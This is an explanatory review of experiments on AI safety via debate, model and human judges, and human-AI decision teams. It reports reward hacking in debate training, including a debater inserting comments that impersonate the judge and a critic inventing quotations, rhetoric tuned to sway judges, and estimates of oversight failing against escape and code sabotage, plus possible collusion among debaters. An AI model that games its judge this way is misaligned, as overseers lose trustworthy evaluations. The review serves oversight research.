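According to the paper's abstract, debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 percentage points, and sceptics by 4.7. Those figures are the gaps in accuracy between debate and consultancy at the end of the sessions. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The groups differed in their response to consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' by 5. The 4.7-point gap among sceptics could well be due to chance.

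Having a second debater apparently did little to help mainstream judges discover their mistakes, but it did a lot to stop someone else from talking them out of the truth. These judges went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions, with either a debate or a consultant. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Across both groups, when a consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the true one, the judge changed her mind about half the time.

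Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. Rahman and colleagues compared the judges' stated confidence with their results using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who says "50%" every time scores 0.25, so judges would have scored better after consultancies by always giving that answer.

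In this experiment, the AI systems still had the advantage of hidden information, because they had reference documents that the judges lacked. The judges were also unusually experienced, having completed an average of nearly nine debates each.

### Debate and consultancy in 2026

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a larger series of experiments with 507 people, who each took part in only one session. The debaters were two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5. They had no special documents, but they presumably had far more information than the judges about the ten scientific and technological topics debated.

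One topic was supersonic aircraft. A judge first said whether she thought people had built planes that fly reliably at or above the speed of sound. She then chose between two narrower statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. She then read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Someone who thinks supersonic planes never existed is likely to choose the false statement at first, so the experimenters could test whether debate corrects people who start with a mistaken belief about the subject.

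Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests in the study, was .028, meaning that chance alone would produce a change this large roughly 3% of the time. Among the 80 people who talked to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

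The number of judges who changed their answers shows the same pattern as in the COVID-19 study:

| First answer | Switched after a debate | Switched after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

Consultants corrected about 41% of the wrong answers, slightly more than the 35% for debates, but they also overturned 44% of the right answers, compared with 11% for debates. Consultants were about equally persuasive whether or not they were telling the truth, and the main effect of adding an opponent was to make lies less persuasive. This is some of the best evidence from human judges for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

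The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate, though, because those 92 judges began below the 50% expected by chance. In two other experiments, people read the same kind of debate and then joined a group discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points before the discussion, but neither increase was statistically significant after adjustment. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about ten points.

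Debate also failed to correct many mistaken judges. Of the 92 judges, the 45 who began with the wrong general belief about their topic went from 20.0% correct to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Those who began with the right general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, and people who start at 20% have more room to improve, so it is hard to say whether debate helps the mistaken more.

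The paper's claim that the benefit carries over to related questions is weaker. In that experiment, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic, such as whether a supersonic plane that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. A test of whether 58.4% was better than guessing gave an adjusted p-value of 1.0, so it provided no real evidence of an effect. Carro and colleagues infer transfer mainly because this score was close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered the debated question itself. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so there may have been no transfer at all.

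### Panels of human judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the experiments, they grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and counted their existing answers as votes. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident judges raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest human accuracy in the study.

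These results are good but unsurprising. If three judges make independent errors and each is right 58.6% of the time, their majority will be right about 63% of the time. Of the 72 panels, 47 reached the right answer with weighting by confidence and 45 without it, so the apparent advantage of weighting comes from two panels.

The average also hides a big difference between panels. After the debate, the weighted vote was correct 86.1% of the time on panels where most members had started with the right general belief, and 44.4% where most had started with the wrong one. This fits the theoretical warning that a vote preserves errors most of the jury share. An organisation that recruits all its judges from one profession could have this problem without noticing, because it could mistake their agreement for reliability.

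Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, 105 people each exchanged arguments with two AI models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, a company that wants several judges should collect their verdicts separately, which is also cheaper than holding a meeting.

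### AI judges in the same studies

Carro's results were more mixed than the paper's title, which says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate. When the models judged without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this was not quite significant, and three other commercial models barely changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

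These models could often answer correctly before the debate, which left little room for improvement. Carro and colleagues therefore told some judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. GPT-4o then gained about 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 10. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to become more fixed in whichever belief it was assigned. With a false belief, it was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after, although that drop could be chance. It is hard to know what these results mean for judges with real beliefs, because the instructions told the models both to answer from an assigned perspective and to abandon it if the debate gave them good reason. A model that stayed wrong may have been following instructions.

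People improved more than most of the AI models did, but Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often than the human judges, even after losing six points. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges with human-like profiles of age, politics and beliefs also did better than people, reaching 78.5% after debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for the same model without a profile. An engineer choosing a judge for these questions would pick a model. The argument for human judges is stronger for questions on which models share a mistake or have a reason to deceive, but these experiments tested neither case.

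Discussion made AI judges more accurate only when the panel mixed different models. The accuracy of mixed panels of seven rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after they discussed the debate. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right.

### Debaters who exploit the judge

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Gefei Liu and four colleagues at Brown University, October 2026) tested what happens when a debater uses rhetoric designed to exploit common weaknesses in human judgement. The debates were about four detective stories. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. One debater accuses the real thief, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the other accuses an innocent colonel with large coat pockets.

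Each of 369 people read one six-turn debate, without seeing the story, and said who was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used one of four rhetorical devices, which involved length, technical-sounding language, faulty logic or an emphasis on early information. The device helped the side accusing the real culprit in half of these debates and the side accusing the innocent suspect in the other half.

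People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that side used a rhetorical device and 49.7% when the other side did. Liu and colleagues report half of that difference, 8.6 points, as the average shift towards the side using the device (p = .002, confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). Rhetoric can therefore sway people even when an opponent is arguing the other side, but this result is not enough to support the word "compromised" in the paper's title.

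The study does not show which of the four devices work. Their estimated effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. This does little to weaken the overall result, because all four effects were in the same direction and only about 75 people saw each device. But the experiment is not enough evidence to justify redesigning a debate protocol to ban any one of them.

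How Liu and colleagues chose the debates matters more. They tried each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the side using the device and none changed the other way. They rewrote each debate that failed until it passed. So the 8.6 points measure the effect of rhetoric selected for its influence on AI judges, and ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win also selects for whatever influences the judge, much more thoroughly than this screening did. The screening therefore makes the experiment more realistic for someone worried about trained debaters.

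A bigger departure from the inventors' proposal for debate is that the opponent never responded to the device. When Liu and colleagues added one to a debate, they rewrote only that side's turns and left the other side's words unchanged. The opponent therefore could not point out that an argument was padded or illogical, although exposing such tricks is a large part of the opponent's role. When Michael was asked in his talk whether debate would encourage manipulation, he answered that we have to rely on "the other debater pointing out those issues", a defence that this experiment did not test.

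There is a little evidence that exposure would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who saw a device. But they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. People were also poor at noticing rhetoric unaided, reporting bias in 55% of debates with a device and 49% of those without.

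In the raw figures, the 72 people who read a debate without any device chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when the first speaker used a device. The devices therefore appear to have helped only the second speaker. This may be due to chance, because the group was small. But the 8.6-point figure comes from a statistical model based on the assumption that a device helps both speakers equally, and the data don't fit that assumption very well.

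Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. This looks like a much larger bias than any of the devices caused, but that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. An experiment that reversed the order within each story could test whether speaking order or the difficulty of the stories explains the gap.

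Overall, people identified the culprit only about half the time, and did no better when neither side used a device. Liu and colleagues made the stories difficult on purpose by picking the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most often believed guilty. They did not ask people for a verdict before the debate or include a consultant for comparison, so the study cannot show whether debate helped, hurt or made no difference.

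### How both 2026 results can be right

Carro's experiments measured whether people know more after a debate than before it, while Liu's measured whether changing one side's style changes the verdict. Debate can improve people's judgement on average and still be open to manipulation.

Suppose people pick the honest side 58% of the time in a plain debate. If only the liar uses a device that lowers this rate by 8.6 percentage points, it falls to about 49% and the benefit of debate is gone. If both sides use devices and the effects cancel out, the rate stays at 58%. This rough calculation combines results from two studies that used different questions, so it shows only that a bias of this size is large compared with the gains debate has produced without hidden documents.

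Competitive training would presumably teach both debaters to use whatever works, so it matters whether the effects would cancel out. Optimists can argue that an honest debater has the evidence as well as every rhetorical trick available to a liar. Pessimists can reply that rhetoric is most useful to the side with weak evidence. Liu and colleagues gave a rhetorical device to only one side at a time, so their results don't favour either argument.

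The kind of question may matter too, since debate may be better at giving people facts they lack than at helping them weigh facts they have already heard. In Carro's debates about supersonic flight, the honest debater could bring up Concorde, which many judges have heard of, so the false statement was hard to defend. Liu's debaters worked from the same fixed set of facts and could not introduce new evidence in their rebuttals, so they mostly offered rival interpretations. The reading experiments fit this explanation, since the gains appeared only when the judge could not see the story.

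The studies also had different results on whether confident judges are more accurate. In Carro's experiments, judges who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all the judges in that analysis. In Liu's, the most confident people were right less than half the time, and more confident people were somewhat more likely to side with the debater using a device. Weighting a panel's votes by confidence worked best with ordinary debaters, but it could give extra influence to people a manipulative debater had fooled.

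Researchers who mainly design oversight protocols can take the 2026 results as fairly good news. An opponent protected people from false arguments in two separate studies, and better rules might fix the fault found in Liu's experiment, for example by letting the opponent challenge an argument's style as well as its content. Liu and colleagues write that debate is "not a hopeless endeavor". Their own proposals would give the judge scoring rubrics, which competitive debating already uses, and checklists, which have made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent. But a checklist may not work as well against a debater who has trained against it.

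A psychologist or human factors researcher is more likely to ask how well these judges represent people who do the job every day. Liu's participants had to open every turn in order and wait before moving on, and they earned a bonus for a correct verdict. Carro's team recruited about 690 people and kept 507, dropping those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. These methods are sensible, but they mean the results describe people who were paying attention. Michael expects debate to need about as much investment as companies already put into RLHF, including a great deal of human feedback. Judges at that scale would read many more debates than anyone did in these studies, and probably with less care.

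## Debate experiments with AI models as judges

Engineers often use a language model as the judge because its verdicts are cheap. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models, about 150 times as many as from people. Engineers can also freeze the model so that another team can later test new debates with exactly the same judge.

Scale matters even more when researchers train the debaters, because in reinforcement learning a system attempts a task many times and each attempt needs a score. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school maths with another model as the judge. Each training step required 64 verdicts and each run lasted at least 150 steps, so 42 runs took more than 400,000 verdicts. Longer tasks are even harder for people to judge. One attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (fragments of words),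 according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about their work at Google DeepMind, and nobody could read that much between training steps.

### A weak model in place of a person

It is hard to test directly whether people could supervise AI that is much more capable than they are, because nobody can check a human judge's verdict without knowing the right answer. So researchers take questions with known answers and use two models of different ability. The stronger model debates against a copy of itself and the weaker one judges, with the gap in ability between them representing the gap between future AI and people.

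*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine sets of two-choice questions, including reading, maths, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on every set. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that a consultant is easy to beat when it has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether the judge does better with a debate than by answering alone. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though giving the judge the article helped more. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate helped a little or not at all.

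Kenton and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they looked at cases where the stronger model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges believed a lone consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the stronger model faced an opponent, judges were much better at noticing that it had chosen wrongly, but somewhat worse at accepting its correct answers. The researchers trained no debaters and used no human judges, and they described both as limitations.

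Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the supervisor's rating in a game is G and the other system's is H, the supervisor's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A supervisor 400 points behind in a particular game therefore wins about one time in eleven. Engels and colleagues fitted these ratings for four games and related them to each model's general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general ability, even with the best possible chain of intermediate supervisors. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding sabotage in computer code and 9.4% for stopping a simulated escape. All four fell further with larger gaps. The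 debate estimate is barely above chance, because a debate judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing.

The gap in ability between debaters and judge may not be the right thing to measure. In the main debate task of the same experiments, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters, so the judge's own ability may matter more than the gap.

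Wang's results suggest the same thing, although his experiment had no debate. He measured how soon a judge came to accept half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. In one comparison, a judge about six times the size of the model it scored reached that point 3.5 times sooner than a larger judge that was only about five times the size of the model it scored. If the gap between judge and model were decisive, the first judge should have lasted at least as long. Across twelve pairings, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were less deeply fooled by the end, while the size of the gap had no clear effect. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the model it scored. But if the judge's own ability determines the result, a small model isn't a good substitute for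 a person just because the gap is the same size.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when debate helps a weak judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). Despite the title, they did not train any models. In their debates, a proposer answers a question and argues for its answer, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. They compared this with having the proposer argue alone for the answer it gave, which is a fairer test than using a consultant that has to lie half the time.

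The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

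| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked: alone with proposer | Judge checked: in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
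| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the share of incorrect answers that judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. This improvement is useful for training because rewarding bad answers teaches a model to produce more of them.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In both failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present, often just summarising what the critic had said. This looks a lot like automation bias in people, though the cause may be different.

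Letting the two sides rebut each other rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with or without the rebuttals. The benefit also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt, and a simpler prompt cut the first gain in the table from 14.0 points to 7.3. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the explanation has already changed slightly. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added maths problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability for the judge.

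### Training debaters against a model judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports the most direct test of the original proposal. It is the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts replace people's ratings. Both kinds of feedback carry a risk of reward hacking.

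Kenton and colleagues used competition maths problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge gives eight independent verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Alice and Bob are the same model, roughly comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and training improves it in both roles. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed and can solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training starts slightly below that level and soon surpasses it.

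For comparison, they trained Alice with the same judge but without Bob. They also trained her once with the answer key in place of a judge, to see roughly how well she could do with perfect feedback. In the other runs, they used the answer key only to measure results.

Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing so in about 90% of cases 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

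Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of what she lost by having a fallible judge:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

This percentage is not very reliable, because it depends on a two-point gain and a single run with the answer key. The stability is more important, because on a real task without an answer key, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked. A method whose accuracy stays at its peak is therefore much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

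Under the usual instructions, Bob was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, and by the end it rarely conceded anything, so it did not become an honest critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept this. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. After training, they discard Bob and keep only Alice's first answer.

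They are less happy with how he won. In early experiments without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues concluded that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless the designers restrict the players. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits worked, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated.

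A word limit restricts good arguments along with bad ones. If Alice has made a subtle mistake, Bob may need more than 150 words to explain it to a weaker judge, which Kenton and colleagues consider a real drawback. Debate theory suggests that short critiques could be enough, because Bob only has to point to one false step. But this judge had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a false step can still end in the right number. The judge might therefore need to solve the problem itself even after finding a flaw.

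Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under fifty words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them. Allowing Alice a rebuttal largely made up for the judge's weakness, even though rebuttals had made no difference with the normal judge. So the finding in May that rebuttals are useless may apply only to debaters that haven't learned to bluff, or to judges that can detect bluffing.

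### Which results should carry over to people

A model trained against a judge will find that judge's mistakes, and this is the result most likely to carry over to human judges. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that it is true of any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Liu's detective-story experiment suggests that people can be exploited too. If a set of rules lets Bob speak last and rewards him only for rejections, its failure with a model judge is a good reason to distrust it with human judges.

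The particular tricks are less likely to work on human judges. One of Wang's judges approved a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, which most people would catch if they checked. A comment in Alice's solution announcing that the judge is convinced probably wouldn't impress a person either. But a person might get tired after forty critiques, which a frozen model does not, so a word limit that suits Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a poor guide to the right limit for a person.

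Experiments with model judges should be more reliable for comparing methods than for measuring the size of an effect. Rahman and colleagues found that two model judges, like the human judges in their study, were easily misled by a consultant but less so after a debate. The comparison between methods still needs checking each time, because Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but not most of their model judges.

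Evidence is mixed on whether models respond to arguments as people do. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models agreed with human raters about the quality of debate speeches as much as the raters agreed with each other. But *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that, on questions with no agreed answer, model judges kept their initial position whichever models were debating. The more decisive judges also matched the spread of human answers less closely. Even a model that agrees with people about which speeches are good could be deceived by different lies.

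### The objection from social science

A social scientist would question the construct validity of these experiments, because they measure how accurately a small model judges a large one, while researchers often want to draw conclusions about human oversight. Debate researchers have partly conceded this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) lists the lack of human judges as a limitation, especially on subjective questions where a judge's prior beliefs matter.

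Showing that a model usually agrees with people isn't enough to answer the objection, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains. It cites a comparison of models with 156 published experiments, in which the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. Depending on the model, they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, so someone who relied on them would have found many false effects along with the real ones.

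A model judge can agree with people in most debates and still give an experiment the opposite result. Suppose researchers want to know whether long speeches by the liar mislead judges, and they run 500 debates with short speeches and 500 with long ones. People pick the honest side in 60% of the short debates and 50% of the long ones, so the long speeches mislead them. The model gives the same verdicts as people in every short debate. In the long ones it differs from them in 100 cases, and it is right each time. It therefore agrees with people in 90% of all the debates, but it picks the honest side in 60% of the short ones and 70% of the long ones. An experimenter who used only the model would conclude that long speeches help the judge.

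The model's errors are related to what the experiment varies, and researchers can't discover this without collecting some human verdicts. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends checking models against people for every new application.

Hullman and colleagues suggest a compromise called statistical calibration. In a simple version, the model judges every debate and people judge a random sample of the same debates. The estimate of human accuracy is then

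the model's accuracy on all debates + (people's accuracy − the model's accuracy on the sample).

In the example, people would score about 20 points lower than the model on the sample of long debates, which would bring the estimate back down from 70% to about 50%. Combining the model's verdicts with this correction can make a study more precise than using the human verdicts alone, but only if the model predicts people reasonably well. In debate training, the debaters keep changing, so a correction based on the arguments they used last week may be wrong for the ones they learn next.

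### If the judge will be a model anyway

Engineers can reasonably reply that many future judges will not be people. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to score the next generation during training, while people would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the method. If so, an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judges a stronger Gemini model is a small-scale version of the intended use, and it hardly matters whether the judge resembles a person. Kenton and colleagues also make this argument, but they warn that a much larger capability gap, or a judge less similar to the debaters, might produce different kinds of failure.

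This reply seems right about training. A study of human judges would not have revealed that Alice learns to impersonate the judge, and a developer who trains with model judges needs to know that. The reply also implies that results from human judges may not carry over to the systems companies build, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to settle the matter with psychology experiments.

But it leaves the auditing to people, and none of these experiments tested whether they can do it. Auditors would have to notice that a judge had started to accept bad arguments, perhaps from a small sample of very long transcripts. They would also have to consider whether the debaters were really competing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before that is likely.

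The reply is also weakest on the tasks where developers most need a judge. In maths, an answer key can show that a model judge has gone wrong. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to extend debate to "fuzzy" tasks such as good writing and open-ended research, which have no answer key. They suggest measuring success with a more powerful model that takes no part in the training. A social scientist would want to know how anyone knows the more powerful model is right. For a question of taste or values, checking this would probably mean comparing its verdicts with those of people who had thought carefully about the same cases.

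## Experiments on people making decisions with AI assistance

Auditing a model judge is one example of human-AI teaming, in which a person and an AI system share a task or one checks the other. Psychologists, doctors and computer scientists have run hundreds of experiments on this, mostly without AI safety in mind. A typical participant looks at a case, such as a medical scan or a hotel review, sees an AI's recommendation and makes the final decision. The experimenters compare the participants' accuracy with that of people working alone and, less often, of the AI alone.

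Comparing the assisted person with the AI alone can change the conclusion about whether the two should work together. If a doctor goes from 70% correct to 80% with the help of a system that is right 90% of the time alone, the system has helped her, but her patients would have done better with the system alone. Researchers call the result synergy only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

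### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation so that results on different scales can be compared. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), a small loss by the usual conventions.

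The average conceals a large split. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46. Where the AI alone was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team had run the same experiment on several tasks, with the same interface and equally accurate AI systems:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
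| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. A birdwatcher can often see that the AI has misidentified a species, whereas someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, it is a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where the AI is stronger.

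Results also varied with the kind of task. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose between set options, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing text or making images. The creative gain came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most oversight consists of decisions, such as whether to approve an action or which debater won.

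Most of these experiments used older AI systems that sorted cases into categories. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), by the same researchers, covers only generative AI. It uses AI agents to find papers, extract their results and keep the analysis up to date. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

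The second figure is based on just 171 results because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Because the intervals overlap and the tasks differ, the results don't show that teams have got worse since 2023. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its AI systems are probably well behind current ones. Still, the newer experiments give no sign that better AI has solved the problem.

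### What a reviewer has to achieve

Some arithmetic shows how a fairly careful person can make things worse. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer checks them all. She catches 30% of the errors, which is 3 out of 10, and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct answers, which is 4.5 out of 90. The team's score is

90 − 4.5 + 3 = 88.5.

The result was worse than it would have been without her, even though she accepted 95% of the good answers and found errors that would otherwise have gone through.

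More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she catches and *o* the share of its correct answers that she overturns. She improves accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × o, or equivalently c / o > a / (1 − a).

When the AI is 90% accurate, a reviewer improves on it only if her catch rate is more than nine times her override rate. If she overturns 5% of correct answers, she has to catch over 45% of the errors. At 99% accuracy, the required ratio is 99. Even someone who catches every error must then overturn fewer than about one correct answer in a hundred, and the reviewer in the example would lower accuracy from 99% to 94.35%. A reviewer with the same habits therefore lowers accuracy more as the AI improves, which may partly explain why combinations lose most when the AI is stronger.

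This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. When the AI is 99% accurate, the reviewer overturns 16.5 correct answers for every error she catches, so she is still worth having if a missed error does more than 16.5 times as much harm as a needless override. That seems quite plausible when the error is a deleted database and the override takes a few minutes to fix, as with the permission prompts that AI agents show before risky actions. Experiments that score only accuracy don't measure whether a person is a good safeguard against rare disasters.

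### Explanations and over-reliance

Engineers' natural remedy for poor reviewing was to make the AI explain itself, so that reviewers could accept good reasons and reject bad ones. DARPA, the American military research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI with 12,700 participants in its user studies. Its manager, Matt Turek, reported in a presentation that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, and that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong (Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*). If that held generally, explanations would be what reviewers need.

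*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) questioned earlier studies in which AI explanations had improved people's decisions, finding that the AI alone would usually have done better still. In one study of fake reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone scored 87%. Explanations could produce such a gain just by making people defer to the AI more.

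For a fairer test, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either, scoring 89%. Those who were also shown which words had most influenced the AI scored 88%, so the explanation didn't help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the resulting gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

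Language models produce fluent explanations by default, so the problem could be worse with them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions, along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. They varied what came with each answer, and measured how often people ended up with the right one:

| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
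|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations helped when Theta was right and hurt when it was wrong. Links helped in both cases, though people clicked them only about a quarter of the time.

Whether explanations or links work better depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that is 90% accurate, they would score about 72% with explanations and 69% with links. They would score higher with links only if the AI's accuracy were below about 75%. So a company testing an accurate AI could find that explanations raise its users' average score and miss that they also make users worse at catching errors. This might also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas their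 2024 analysis found no significant effect on synergy.

Turek's more hopeful lesson may hold when an explanation exposes the mistake. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People did better when the explanation contradicted itself. But more capable models presumably contradict themselves less often, and a deceptive model would try not to.

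People also check AI advice less when checking is tedious. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises experiments in which systems that prompted people to think for themselves reduced over-reliance, although people liked these systems less. Making it more worthwhile to check the AI's advice can also help. A company that chooses its review tools by asking reviewers which one they like could easily choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

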